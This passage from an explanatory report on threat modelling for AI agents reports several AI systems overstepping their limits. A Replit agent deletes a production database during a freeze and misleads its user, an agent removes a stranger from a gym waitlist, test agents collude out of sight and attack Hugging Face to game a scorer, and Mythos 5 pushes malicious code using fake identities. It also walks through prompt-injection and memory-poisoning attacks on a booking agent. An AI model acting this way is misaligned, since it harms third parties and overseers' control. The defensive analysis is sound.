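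Some people installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. The analysis that Willison cites found 2,337 such packages, 88 percent of which allowed the malicious versions. A developer could therefore install an agent framework and get the malware with it. If something similar happened on the booking developer's workstation, the attackers could take the database password without emailing the agent.

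### The confused deputy

Unlike the supply-chain attackers, who supplied their own code, an attacker who writes to the booking agent can only send it text. They have to get the agent to use its powers on their behalf, which makes it a confused deputy.

Suppose a customer wants the details of other customers. The attack goes like this:

1. The customer, who has no right to query the database, emails the agent a message with a hidden instruction.
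2. The model follows the instruction and generates a query.
3. The agent runs the query under its own database account.
4. The database checks that account, finds that it has permission, and returns the records.
5. The agent emails the records to the customer.

The database correctly established that the agent was allowed to see the records, but it had no information about who had asked the agent for them. Only the agent received both the request and the records, and the model can't reliably tell a customer's instruction from the developer's.

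Dehghantanha classes this as privilege escalation, another name for STRIDE's elevation of privilege. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort threats by how much autonomy an agent has, and place confused-deputy attacks at the level where it gains tools. A model that can only write text may give a wrong answer, but it has no database account for an attacker to misuse.

The attack works only if the agent has permissions that the customer lacks. If the agent ran each query with the permissions of the customer whose email it was answering, the customer could still trick it, but would get only their own bookings. The developer would also have some evidence of who was behind each request. When every query runs under the agent's account, the database log shows only that the agent read the records. Delegation makes this worse because, as Baek and colleagues observe, a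 long chain of agents can hide who originally authorised an action.

### Tracing an attack through five zones

A list of entry points doesn't show where an attack goes next. Schneider uses five zones to follow it:

- Input surfaces are the channels that bring data into the context, including emails and tool descriptions.
- Planning and reasoning is where the model interprets its goal and chooses the next step.
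- Tool execution covers the actions themselves, such as database queries and outgoing emails.
- Memory and state includes the current conversation and anything the agent keeps for later.
- Inter-agent communication covers messages between agents.

The analyst assigns each component to a zone, lists the ways an attacker could get text into it, and walks through a concrete scenario. At each step, they ask what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and what would happen if that protection failed.

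In an example attack on the booking platform, a customer emails an ordinary question about an invoice on Monday. Below the question is a note saying that reports on failed payments should always be copied to an "accounts" address, which belongs to the customer. The email enters through an input surface. In the planning zone, the model mistakes the note for one of the developer's working rules, and the agent saves it in long-term memory.

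On Friday, the developer asks the agent over Telegram to email them a list of failed payments. The agent retrieves the note from memory and plans to send the list to two addresses instead of one. In the tool execution zone, it queries the database and emails the list to the developer and the customer, who both receive what they asked for. The attack never enters the inter-agent zone because there is only one agent.

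An analyst who looked only at Monday's activity would see a customer's email and a saved note, but no access to the database. Friday's activity shows a legitimate request from the developer and no suspicious email. The analyst can see the danger by following the note from Monday to Friday. The questions are most useful when the agent saves the note. Protection at that point would stop the attack early, but if it fails, the agent treats the attacker's text as its own knowledge from then on.

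Schneider uses OWASP's list to label what the analyst finds, and does not offer the zones as a new list of threats. The method comes from experience with security reviews, so there is no measurement of how many attacks it uncovers.

### Classifying the attack

Once a team has found an attack, it needs a way to record it and compare it with others. Baek and colleagues sort 32 families of threats along four dimensions, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩: the surfaces affected (S), the boundaries (B), the security properties violated (P), and the architectures in which researchers have tested the threat (A). Each dimension can have several labels.

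Applied to the failed-payments attack, the scheme gives this:

| Dimension | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Surface (S) | Memory and Knowledge | The agent stores the false rule. |
| | Reasoning and Planning | The rule changes who should receive the list. |
| | Action and Tools | The agent sends the email. |
| Boundary (B) | Agent–Environment | The customer's text comes in from outside. |
| | Agent–Tool/Service | The agent uses its authority over the database and the email account. |
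| Property (P) | State and Knowledge Integrity | A customer has altered what the agent remembers. |
| | Interaction and Trust Integrity | The agent gives a customer's text the authority of the developer's. |
| | Action and Authorisation Integrity | The agent sends records to somebody who may not have them. |
| | Confidentiality | The customer learns other people's details. |
| Architecture (A) | Single-agent; multi-agent with an unclear layout | Researchers have tested the relevant threat families in these settings. |

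An analyst could also argue for Goal Integrity, since the attacker has added their own aim to the developer's request. The architecture labels need the most care. They come from the four threat families that the attack combines: instruction hijacking, memory poisoning, data leakage and unauthorised action. Researchers have tested each family in both settings, but they may not have tested the combination. A missing label also doesn't mean that an architecture is safe.

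Classifying attacks along several dimensions helps distinguish postmark-mcp from the customer's note. Both violated confidentiality, so a team that sorted attacks only by outcome would group them together. But postmark-mcp, which sent private emails to a stranger, entered through the supply chain and did not affect the agent's reasoning. A filter for suspicious instructions might stop the customer's note, but it would not stop the malicious package.

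Baek and colleagues deliberately leave the order of events out of their scheme. The table alone doesn't show that the attack began on Monday and stayed dormant until Friday, so the team should keep the trace with the table.

### Two quick tests

A full trace takes time, and many developers want to know quickly whether an agent's design is dangerous. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a test called the lethal trifecta. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines these three features:

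- "Access to your private data"
- "Exposure to untrusted content"
- "The ability to externally communicate", if an attacker could use it to get the data out

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- A: it takes in untrustworthy input
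- B: it can reach "sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it can "change state or communicate externally"

A session here lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act on its own and needs, at a minimum, human approval or another reliable check.

Meta's rule is worded more broadly than Willison's test. Property B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, and property C includes changing state, such as deleting a record, even if no information leaves the system. Some summaries treat the two tests as the same. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, for example, describes Meta's rule as allowing an agent at most two of Willison's three properties.

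The booking agent fails both tests. It reads strangers' emails and can query customer records, send messages and alter the database, all without approval. Its developer can't remove the untrusted input because answering customers is part of the agent's job, so the developer has to restrict either what the agent can access or what it can do.

Suppose the developer blocks every way for data to leave, so the agent drafts replies and the developer checks and sends them. The agent no longer has the lethal trifecta, but a malicious email could still get it to cancel other customers' bookings. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomes Meta's rule because it also covers changing state. Under that rule, the agent still has all three properties.

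Meta's rule also has gaps. Its diagram originally marked combining A and C as "safe". Willison, posting as simonw on the forum Hacker News, objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, a separate agent might read support emails and update the platform's public status page. It would never see a customer record, but a malicious email could get it to announce that the platform is closing down.

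The rule has a less obvious gap because it counts properties only "within a session". Suppose the developer splits the booking agent's work between two kinds of session. One answers customers' emails and has no access to the database (A and C). The other accepts only the developer's requests and can query the database and send email (B and C). Each has two properties, so both seem to satisfy the rule. But if they share a long-term memory, the failed-payments attack still works, because the first session saves the customer's note and the second acts on it. Checking each session against the lethal trifecta would miss the attack for the same reason.

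mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's commentary on Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state, and considers this crucial for agents that keep notes. In this case, a yes wouldn't be enough, because the email session would still have only A and C. The developer also has to count the shared memory as an untrustworthy input to the second session. That session then has all three properties and needs supervision.

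Neither test is meant to cover accidents. An agent that reads only its developer's messages can still misunderstand one and delete the wrong bookings. Meta lists agent mistakes among the problems its rule does not address, and calls the rule a supplement to principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs.

### Measuring exposure

The quick tests give a yes-or-no result. Dehghantanha proposes several measures for comparing versions of an agent, including the Unsafe Action Rate and the Privilege-Escalation Distance.

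The Unsafe Action Rate (UAR) is the share of test scenarios in which the agent does something that violates its policy:

UAR = number of scenarios with a violation ÷ total number of scenarios

If the booking agent breaks its rules in 5 of 200 scenarios, its UAR is 2.5 percent. This figure depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. Dehghantanha's definition includes harmless scenarios as well as attacks. If 100 of the 200 were ordinary customer questions that caused no trouble, the rate for attacks alone would be 5 percent. A scenario where the agent reveals one email address also counts the same as one where it deletes the database.

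The Privilege-Escalation Distance (PED) doesn't require any tests. The analyst draws a graph of the system, with an arrow wherever one stage can influence another, and finds the shortest route from an untrusted input to a privileged action:

PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and all privileged actions π

Here dist is the number of arrows on the shortest path from u to π. On a simple graph of the booking platform, one arrow leads from the support email to the model and another from the model to the database query, which gives a PED of 2. If the developer adds a program that checks every query, that path grows to 3 arrows. But the system's PED stays at 2 as long as the model can send customers' data by email without a similar check.

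A higher PED is supposed to mean more barriers for an attacker. However, it measures the number of stages, not how well they work, so a checker that approves every query adds as much distance as a strict one. An analyst can also raise the number by drawing the same system in more detail. PED is most useful for comparing two designs drawn the same way, and for finding the shortest unprotected route, which is often the one to fix first.

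## Threat catalogues and layered frameworks

An analyst who traces untrusted text through an agent can still miss a kind of attack they have never heard of. A threat catalogue helps by listing things that go wrong in systems of a certain type, usually with examples and suggested defences. A bank's security team and the booking platform's developer can use the same catalogue, because it isn't tied to either system.

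A threat model covers one system. Where a catalogue lists "memory poisoning", the booking platform's threat model would describe the failed-payments attack, in which a customer's email plants a false rule in the agent's memory. To describe that attack, the developer has to know who can email the agent, what it saves and which records it can query. No catalogue contains those facts, so a developer who copies a catalogue still hasn't worked out what can go wrong with their own agent.

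Catalogues also give people a shared vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft, sorts attacks on machine learning by when they happen in the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST wants later standards and practice guides to use these terms. The catalogues below deal more directly with agents.

### OWASP's 17 threats

Version 1.1 of OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, from December 2025, lists 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, with mitigations for each. Six yes-or-no questions about an agent's design lead the reader to the relevant ones:

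1. Does the agent work out its own steps? An attacker could redirect its goals (T6), the agent could pursue a goal by harmful or deceptive means (T7), or nobody could reconstruct afterwards what it did (T8).
2. Does it rely on stored memory? An attacker could plant false information there (T1), or the agent could store a falsehood that the model generated and build on it (T5).
3. Does it act through tools? An attacker could trick it into misusing a tool it is allowed to use (T2), exploit badly managed permissions (T3), exhaust its resources (T4), get it to run malicious code (T11), abuse a protocol such as MCP (T16), or tamper with a component it depends on (T17).
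4. Does the system rely on authentication? An attacker could impersonate a user or an agent (T9).
5. Does it need people in order to work? An attacker could overwhelm the person who approves its actions (T10) or use the agent to manipulate its user (T15).
6. Does it consist of several agents? An attacker could corrupt their messages (T12), a rogue agent could operate among them (T13), or someone could exploit the way they delegate work (T14).

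OWASP illustrates each threat with short scenarios, some of which are close to the booking platform's business. In one, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until its memory records chartered flights as free. In another, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call to reserve 500 seats instead of one.

For the booking agent, the six questions give these results:

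| Question | Answer | Threats to consider | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own steps | Yes | T6, T7, T8 | An email gets the agent to look up other customers instead of answering the sender. |
| Memory | Yes | T1, T5 | The agent invents a refund rule, saves it and quotes it to later customers. |
| Tools | Yes | T2, T3, T4, T11, T17, and T16 if it uses MCP | Somebody sends hundreds of long emails, and the developer pays for the model to process them. |
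| Authentication | Yes | T9 | An outsider on Telegram passes for the developer. |
| People | Partly | T15 | The agent passes on a phishing link, and the developer trusts it. |
| Several agents | No | None | |

The developer could easily get the fifth answer wrong. Nobody approves the booking agent's actions, so there is no approver to overwhelm, and a developer who reads the question literally might answer "no". That answer would also rule out T15, even though the developer reads the agent's messages and could act on them. OWASP's example of T15 needs no approval step. An attacker gets a company's AI assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant sends the money.

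The questions remove only four or five of the 17 threats, because an agent with memory and powerful tools is exposed to most of them. They would remove more for a simple agent. Even so, the exercise shows that a stranger could run up the developer's bill for the model. The earlier STRIDE analysis of the booking platform missed this threat, although it included a query that overloads the database.

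OWASP also works through the example of a company copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's email, files and calendar. It considers eleven threats, all of which are on the booking agent's list if that agent uses MCP. The booking agent's list also includes resource overload (T4) and cascading hallucinations (T5), which OWASP leaves out of the copilot example without giving a reason. In one copilot attack, a malicious email gets the assistant to search the employee's files and send what it finds to the attacker in a calendar invitation, a way out for data that a team might not think of.

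OWASP limits its list of 17 threats to those that are new or different in agents, and refers readers to its other guides for the rest. A team that went through all 17 would still need to check for ordinary security flaws, which have no T-number. Such a flaw in the booking website could expose the same customer records without involving the agent.

### Overlapping categories

Some attacks fit several entries. OWASP places agent hijacking, in which an agent reads an attacker's text and then takes actions its user never intended, under both tool misuse (T2) and goal manipulation (T6). Both labels fit the booking platform's log-file attack, because the hidden instruction changes the agent's goal and the agent then misuses the database and its email account. If the instruction came from memory, T1 would also apply, and OWASP lists that case as a tool misuse scenario.

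The entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) has a more serious problem, because OWASP defines it in two ways. The summary table limits T7 to harmful strategies that arise "without direct malicious input", but the longer description and the copilot example include attackers who use prompt injection. A team could not rely on this category to separate accidents from attacks.

Overlap between labels does little harm while a team is looking for threats, since either label could remind someone of the attack. As with STRIDE, it matters more when teams compare results. A team using OWASP's list could record each attack once, with every T-number that fits, much as Baek and colleagues' scheme allows several labels.

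### OWASP's Top 10 for agents

OWASP released a shorter list alongside version 1.1 of the longer one. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) presents the shorter list as a guide to the main risks. The list is part of a set of OWASP documents that also includes a report on the state of agentic AI security and governance. Most of the examples below come from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation hosted by NIST.

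| Code | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | In a variant of EchoLeak, a hidden instruction in an email thread makes Copilot send out the whole conversation. |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent asked to "clean old items" deletes valid records because an attacker has made them look old. |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent, which an attacker uses to make private code public. |
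| ASI04 | Supply-chain vulnerabilities | A GitHub tool returns text suggesting further actions, and the agent carries them out. |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Auto-GPT reads a web page, runs the script it recommends, and the attacker's code escapes from the container. |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Text planted in Gemini's long-term memory affects its answers weeks later. |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | An attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents send it instructions. |
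| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One security agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack, and others shut down the network. |
| ASI09 | Exploiting people's trust in agents | A copilot says that a payment passed its checks, so an employee approves a fraudulent transfer. |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A coding agent on the platform Replit deletes a production database and gives misleading answers about it. |

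Most of the 17 threats have a clear counterpart here, though some have been merged. ASI09, for instance, seems to combine human manipulation with some of what OWASP had listed as overwhelming the approver. Resource overload (T4) and untraceable actions (T8) have no entry of their own. A developer who used only the short list would not be directly reminded to consider the resources needed to process hundreds of emails, or to record which email led to which query.

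OWASP also classifies the same incident differently in its two lists. An attacker added a prompt to the code of Amazon's Q coding agent, telling the agent to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the prompt, but it failed to work as intended. The list of 17 classifies this as a supply-chain compromise, while the Top 10 by Sotiropoulos and colleagues classifies it as tool misuse. Both are reasonable, since the first describes how the prompt arrived and the second describes what it tried to do. The Replit deletion is harder to classify. The Top 10 gives it as an example of a rogue agent. The longer list also puts it under supply chain, although OWASP blames a poorly separated test environment and unchecked commands rather than a tampered component.

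### Expert judgement and incident records

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for applications built on language models, whether or not they are agents. In the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August, excessive agency rose to third place from sixth in 2025. SC Media explains excessive agency as giving an AI system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Prompt injection stayed in first place and sensitive information disclosure in second. According to Invicti, a security company, the entry on excessive agency now refers readers to the agentic Top 10 for cases where the model acts on its own.

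OWASP also changed how it ranks the risks. Earlier editions relied on expert consensus. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* reports that the 2026 ranking is weighted 75 percent on a community vote and 25 percent on incident data. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Michael Bargury of the agent security firm Zenity observed in the September announcement from OWASP (2026) that the vote and the records matched most closely on excessive agency. The booking agent is a clear example, because answering a customer about one booking doesn't require unrestricted access to the database or the freedom to email anybody without approval.

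Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but a ranking based only on incident records would have dropped it from the top ten. OWASP attributes the gap to years of defensive work that has prevented many attacks from succeeding. This is plausible, given how much better newer models resist injection. However, the way incidents are classified could also explain the gap. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent leak customer records, somebody who sees only the leak may classify it as sensitive information disclosure. The attack would then count towards the second-ranked risk instead of prompt injection. To find out how often this happens, OWASP would need to record an incident's cause separately from its outcome.

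Misinformation, meaning false but credible output, shows a gap in the other direction. It rose two places, and Invicti considers even this rise conservative because practitioners still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. Since the vote counts three times as much as the data, voters with outdated views can keep a risk ranked too low.

Neither Top 10 ranks risks for a particular deployment. Excessive agency ranks third across many applications, but it could be the booking platform's biggest problem, or a minor one if the agent could reach only a test database. The T-numbers in the longer list are labels, so T1 isn't necessarily worse than T17. The developer still has to judge how likely each threat is on this platform and how much harm it would do.

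The September announcement also introduced the Agent Control Standard, for enforcing limits while an agent runs, and a crosswalk that links OWASP's guidance to compliance frameworks.

### MITRE ATLAS

OWASP's lists cover risks, whereas ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, organises what attackers do. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies.

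EC-Council, a cybersecurity training body, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies in MITRE ATLAS. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since version 5.1.0 had 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques in November 2025, 140 in total, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so EC-Council's count will soon be out of date. The project they describe contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and its latest phase ended with the April 2026 updates.

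Many of the additions concern agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and for discovering its tools and the events that trigger it. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name suits agents better because an attacker can make an agent call a tool without compromising the tool.

Zenity, which worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, explains how an attacker can use an agent's tools to exfiltrate data. The attacker's prompt gets the agent to call a tool that can write or send something, with the stolen data in the tool's input. The agent could put the data in an email, a document, a customer record or a generated image. The action may look legitimate to the service that receives it.

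The log-file attack on the booking platform becomes a sequence of ATLAS techniques:

1. The hidden instruction in the customer's attachment is an LLM prompt injection.
2. The agent's query to the production database is an AI agent tool invocation.
3. The customer records it returns are data from AI services, in the sub-technique for data obtained through an agent's tools.
4. The email to the attacker is exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation.

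A sequence like this preserves the order of events, which a list of STRIDE categories loses. It also lets the developer compare the attack with others that use the same steps. MITRE (2026) compared attacks on OpenClaw, the software that runs the booking agent, by mapping them to ATLAS and drawing their paths. It looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on, because a defence there can stop several attacks. On the booking platform, the emails, web pages and Telegram messages in the attack tree all have to make the model call a tool before they can do much damage, so a check on tool calls would cover more attacks than a filter on email.

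ATLAS gives some help with setting priorities. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones. Other things being equal, an attack with a long record deserves more attention than one that has only been proposed. But a mature technique is no threat to the booking platform if it targets systems the developer doesn't use. ATLAS also catalogues only adversaries' behaviour, so it gives little help with an agent that deletes bookings because it misunderstood its developer.

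### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) combines a threat catalogue with a method. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) asks the team to divide its system into seven layers, look for threats within and across them, and then assess the risks, plan mitigations and keep monitoring.

| Layer | What it covers | A threat from Huang's list | On the booking platform |
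|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and users that agents deal with | Impersonating an agent | Customers, email and Telegram |
| 6. Security and compliance | Safeguards across all the other layers | Evading an AI security agent | Access rules, but no AI security agent |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Leaking sensitive data through logs | Records of what the agent did |
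| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines the agent runs on | Moving from one compromised machine to another | The developer's workstation |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software used to build agents | A malicious library | OpenClaw and its plugins |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and other stored data | Tampering with data | The production database and the agent's memory |
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model itself | A hidden trigger in the model | The Claude model |

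Layer 6 is the least useful to the booking developer. Huang describes it as covering security and compliance in general, but every threat listed there concerns AI agents that do security work, and the booking platform has no such agents.

Huang names five threats that cross layers: supply-chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one part of a system to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread from one agent to others. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the container where an agent runs, in layer 4, then adds malicious data to the agent's data store in layer 2. The model is later trained on that data, which damages layer 1. The last step wouldn't work on the booking platform, because its developer doesn't train the model. An attacker who broke into the workstation could still plant a false rule in the agent's memory, and the model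 would read it without having to be retrained.

A trace by Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, is closer to the booking platform. They used TITO, a program that scans source code for threats, on an agent that could run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. The most interesting was a prompt injection that moved through three layers:

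- In layer 1, a user's text reaches the model with no check on its meaning and changes what the model does.
- In layer 3, the agent's software accepts the model's choice of tool without checking whether it is allowed.
- In layer 4, the tool runs, which gives the attacker the shell, the database and a way to send data out.

The agent also saves its conversations in long-term memory, so the injected text can influence later sessions. Four other findings were places where data crossed a trust boundary unchecked. Each looked minor alone, but together they showed that nothing checked the input between the user and the database. The booking agent has much the same design, and the same trace would describe the log-file attack.

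The layers are no easier to apply consistently than OWASP's categories. Huang's original article lists tool misuse under layer 7, the ecosystem, but the trace shows tools acting in layer 4, the infrastructure. Bishop Fox similarly placed an agent's excessive access in two different layers. Two independent teams would probably disagree about where tools belong, since the framework's own creator has assigned them to different layers.

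Leath and Huang argue that STRIDE describes what can go wrong at one component or boundary, while MAESTRO explains how an agent's planning, tools and memory let a problem spread across components and over time. Their scan is weak evidence for this because they don't compare TITO's results with those of analysts using STRIDE, or with a list of known flaws in the code. TITO also uses an extended version of STRIDE and traces attack paths, so its results may not be due to MAESTRO's layers. An analyst who applied ordinary STRIDE to the whole path could find the same attack, as with EchoLeak. Leath and Huang add that every agent with tools they have scanned had critical findings. This may well be true, but then a critical finding doesn't distinguish a dangerous agent from a fairly safe one.

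Independent evidence is scarce. Bishop Fox's worked examples come from outside the Cloud Security Alliance and show that an analyst can use the layers to describe an agent's weaknesses, but the examples don't measure how many threats an analyst finds that way.

OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but chose not to base its threat list on MAESTRO or any other single methodology. It says methodologies "can impose cognitive barriers" that put off newcomers trying to understand unfamiliar threats. It also wanted to concentrate on what is specific to agents, whereas MAESTRO covers traditional machine learning and application security as well. OWASP therefore explains its threats with a diagram of a typical agent and advises teams to choose whichever methodology suits their organisation.

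This is a sensible way for a solo developer to start. Checking the 17 threats against a diagram takes an afternoon, and the developer can borrow from MAESTRO without adopting all of it. Layer 5 is a good part to borrow because the booking platform's diagram shows no logs. The developer needs a record of the agent's actions to investigate an attack, but that record would contain customers' emails and database query results, so it would be another place where somebody could steal them.

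## Threats that need no attacker

Most entries in these catalogues involve an attacker. MITRE ATLAS lists only attackers' techniques, and OWASP's entry for misaligned behaviour (T7) mixes accidents with attacks. A team therefore has to decide for itself whether its threat model should cover unintended harm.

Van hamme and colleagues advise teams to include accidents as a threat source whenever a system uses tools on its own. One reason to leave accidents out is that a list of everything an agent could get wrong would never end. Another is that software teams already catch ordinary mistakes through testing and code review, but these happen before a program runs. If a booking agent writes a new database query for each request and runs it straight away, no tester or reviewer has seen that query.

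Harm without an attacker can come about in three ways:

- In an error, the agent misunderstands a request or carries it out badly.
- An agent uses unwanted means when it pursues the operator's goal in a way the operator would have refused.
- An agent acts deliberately against the operator's wishes when its own reasoning or messages identify an action as off limits and it takes the action anyway.

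"Deliberately" here describes the record an agent leaves. It doesn't settle whether a model has intentions in the way a person does.

### A missing condition

In Van hamme and colleagues' example of an error, a developer gives an agent the routine task of cancelling all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid query but leaves out the condition `payment_status = 'unpaid'`, so the database cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers who have paid receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the reporting dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

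The agent can damage the bookings only if it writes a query that is valid but wrong, and that changes data. The database would reject an invalid query, and one that only read data would give the developer a wrong answer but leave the bookings intact. A sandbox around the agent's commands wouldn't help, because the agent needs access to the database to do its job.

Van hamme and colleagues call this a "qualitatively new risk category" because damage to records on this scale has usually required an attacker. That overstates the change, since a tired administrator can leave out the same condition. But an administrator types the query and sees how many rows it changed, while the developer sees only the agent's reply on Telegram.

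In July 2025, the coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it anyway.

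This may not have been an error. When asked what had happened, the agent said it had run commands without permission and panicked when its queries came back empty. A model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so this one is weak evidence of the cause. Lemkin couldn't tell whether the agent had made up its answer about restoring the data or lacked information about the recovery options. Replit's response didn't depend on resolving these questions. Its chief executive announced automatic separation between development and production databases, better recovery, and a planning-only mode for the agent.

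### The gym waiting list

An agent can also cause harm while doing its task well. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man called Andrew had asked an AI agent, OpenClaw running on a Claude model, to book a popular gym class. The booking platform used the same combination. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent used a flaw in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. Andrew told it to reverse this, but it couldn't, and the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back.

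Accounts differ on whether Andrew asked to be moved up the list before the agent removed the stranger. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asks first, and the agent then removes the stranger. The Next Web, following ABC, reports that the agent had already removed the stranger while testing what it could do. The order affects how much the user is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do, but this argument is much weaker if the agent acted first.

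The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, connected the incident to specification gaming the day after the story broke (ASD, 2026). In specification gaming, an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. This is harder to notice than an error, because the agent's action would pass a test that only checked whether Andrew had moved up the list.

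Clearer instructions may help. The Next Web quotes the journalist Graham Barlow, who now tells every agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Barlow says agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating". Such an instruction gives the agent information it may have lacked, but the Replit case shows that an agent can also violate an instruction it has been given.

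In a similar incident, OpenClaw could misuse somebody else's website while working for the booking platform's developer, or a customer's agent could misuse the developer's website. Van hamme and colleagues list a malicious customer among the platform's threat sources, but Andrew wasn't malicious. ASD advises organisations that run online services to consider that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale. For the booking platform, this means adding customers' agents to the list of threat sources.

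### Acting outside the limits

Two incidents in July 2026 came closer to deliberate disobedience. In both, researchers were testing how well agents could hack, and the agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with the test.

OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another while they took a test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

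The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR reports that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, which makes it deliberate in the sense used here. This doesn't mean they were hostile to people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

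The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse. They used AI agents for much of the analysis and describe those agents as often unreliable, so the counts are better established than the motives.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces them to nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and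 AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. A mistake in some prompts also made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope, although agents misbehaved in some runs without this mistake too. Nobody had specifically told them not to deceive outsiders. On that evidence alone, the incident looks more like agents pursuing their task by unwanted means than agents disobeying instructions.

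Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in AISI's October follow-up report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by replaying the incident in simulation. They restarted the agent from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the agent still continued in 3 of 25 samples. Those three are the clearest evidence that the agent acted against stated wishes, though the instruction was in the summary and not in the original task, where an operator would normally put it.

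The researchers also paused the replays to ask the model about its situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it attacked when it resumed the task under the same conditions. During the task, it often concluded on weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's errors consistently favoured completing the task. They suspect that training rewards this pattern, but they could not check because they had no access to the training process.

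Other models behaved similarly in a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, where six of the eight models tested sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's newer models did so less often, but they also more often identified the exercise as a test of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within its limits), so it is unclear how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

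Hacking exercises with the filters off don't measure how often an agent that answers customers' emails would overstep its limits. But they do show that simply asking the agent is an unreliable check. If the booking developer asks whether it would ever cancel a paid booking without permission and it says no, that is weak evidence about what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

### STPA

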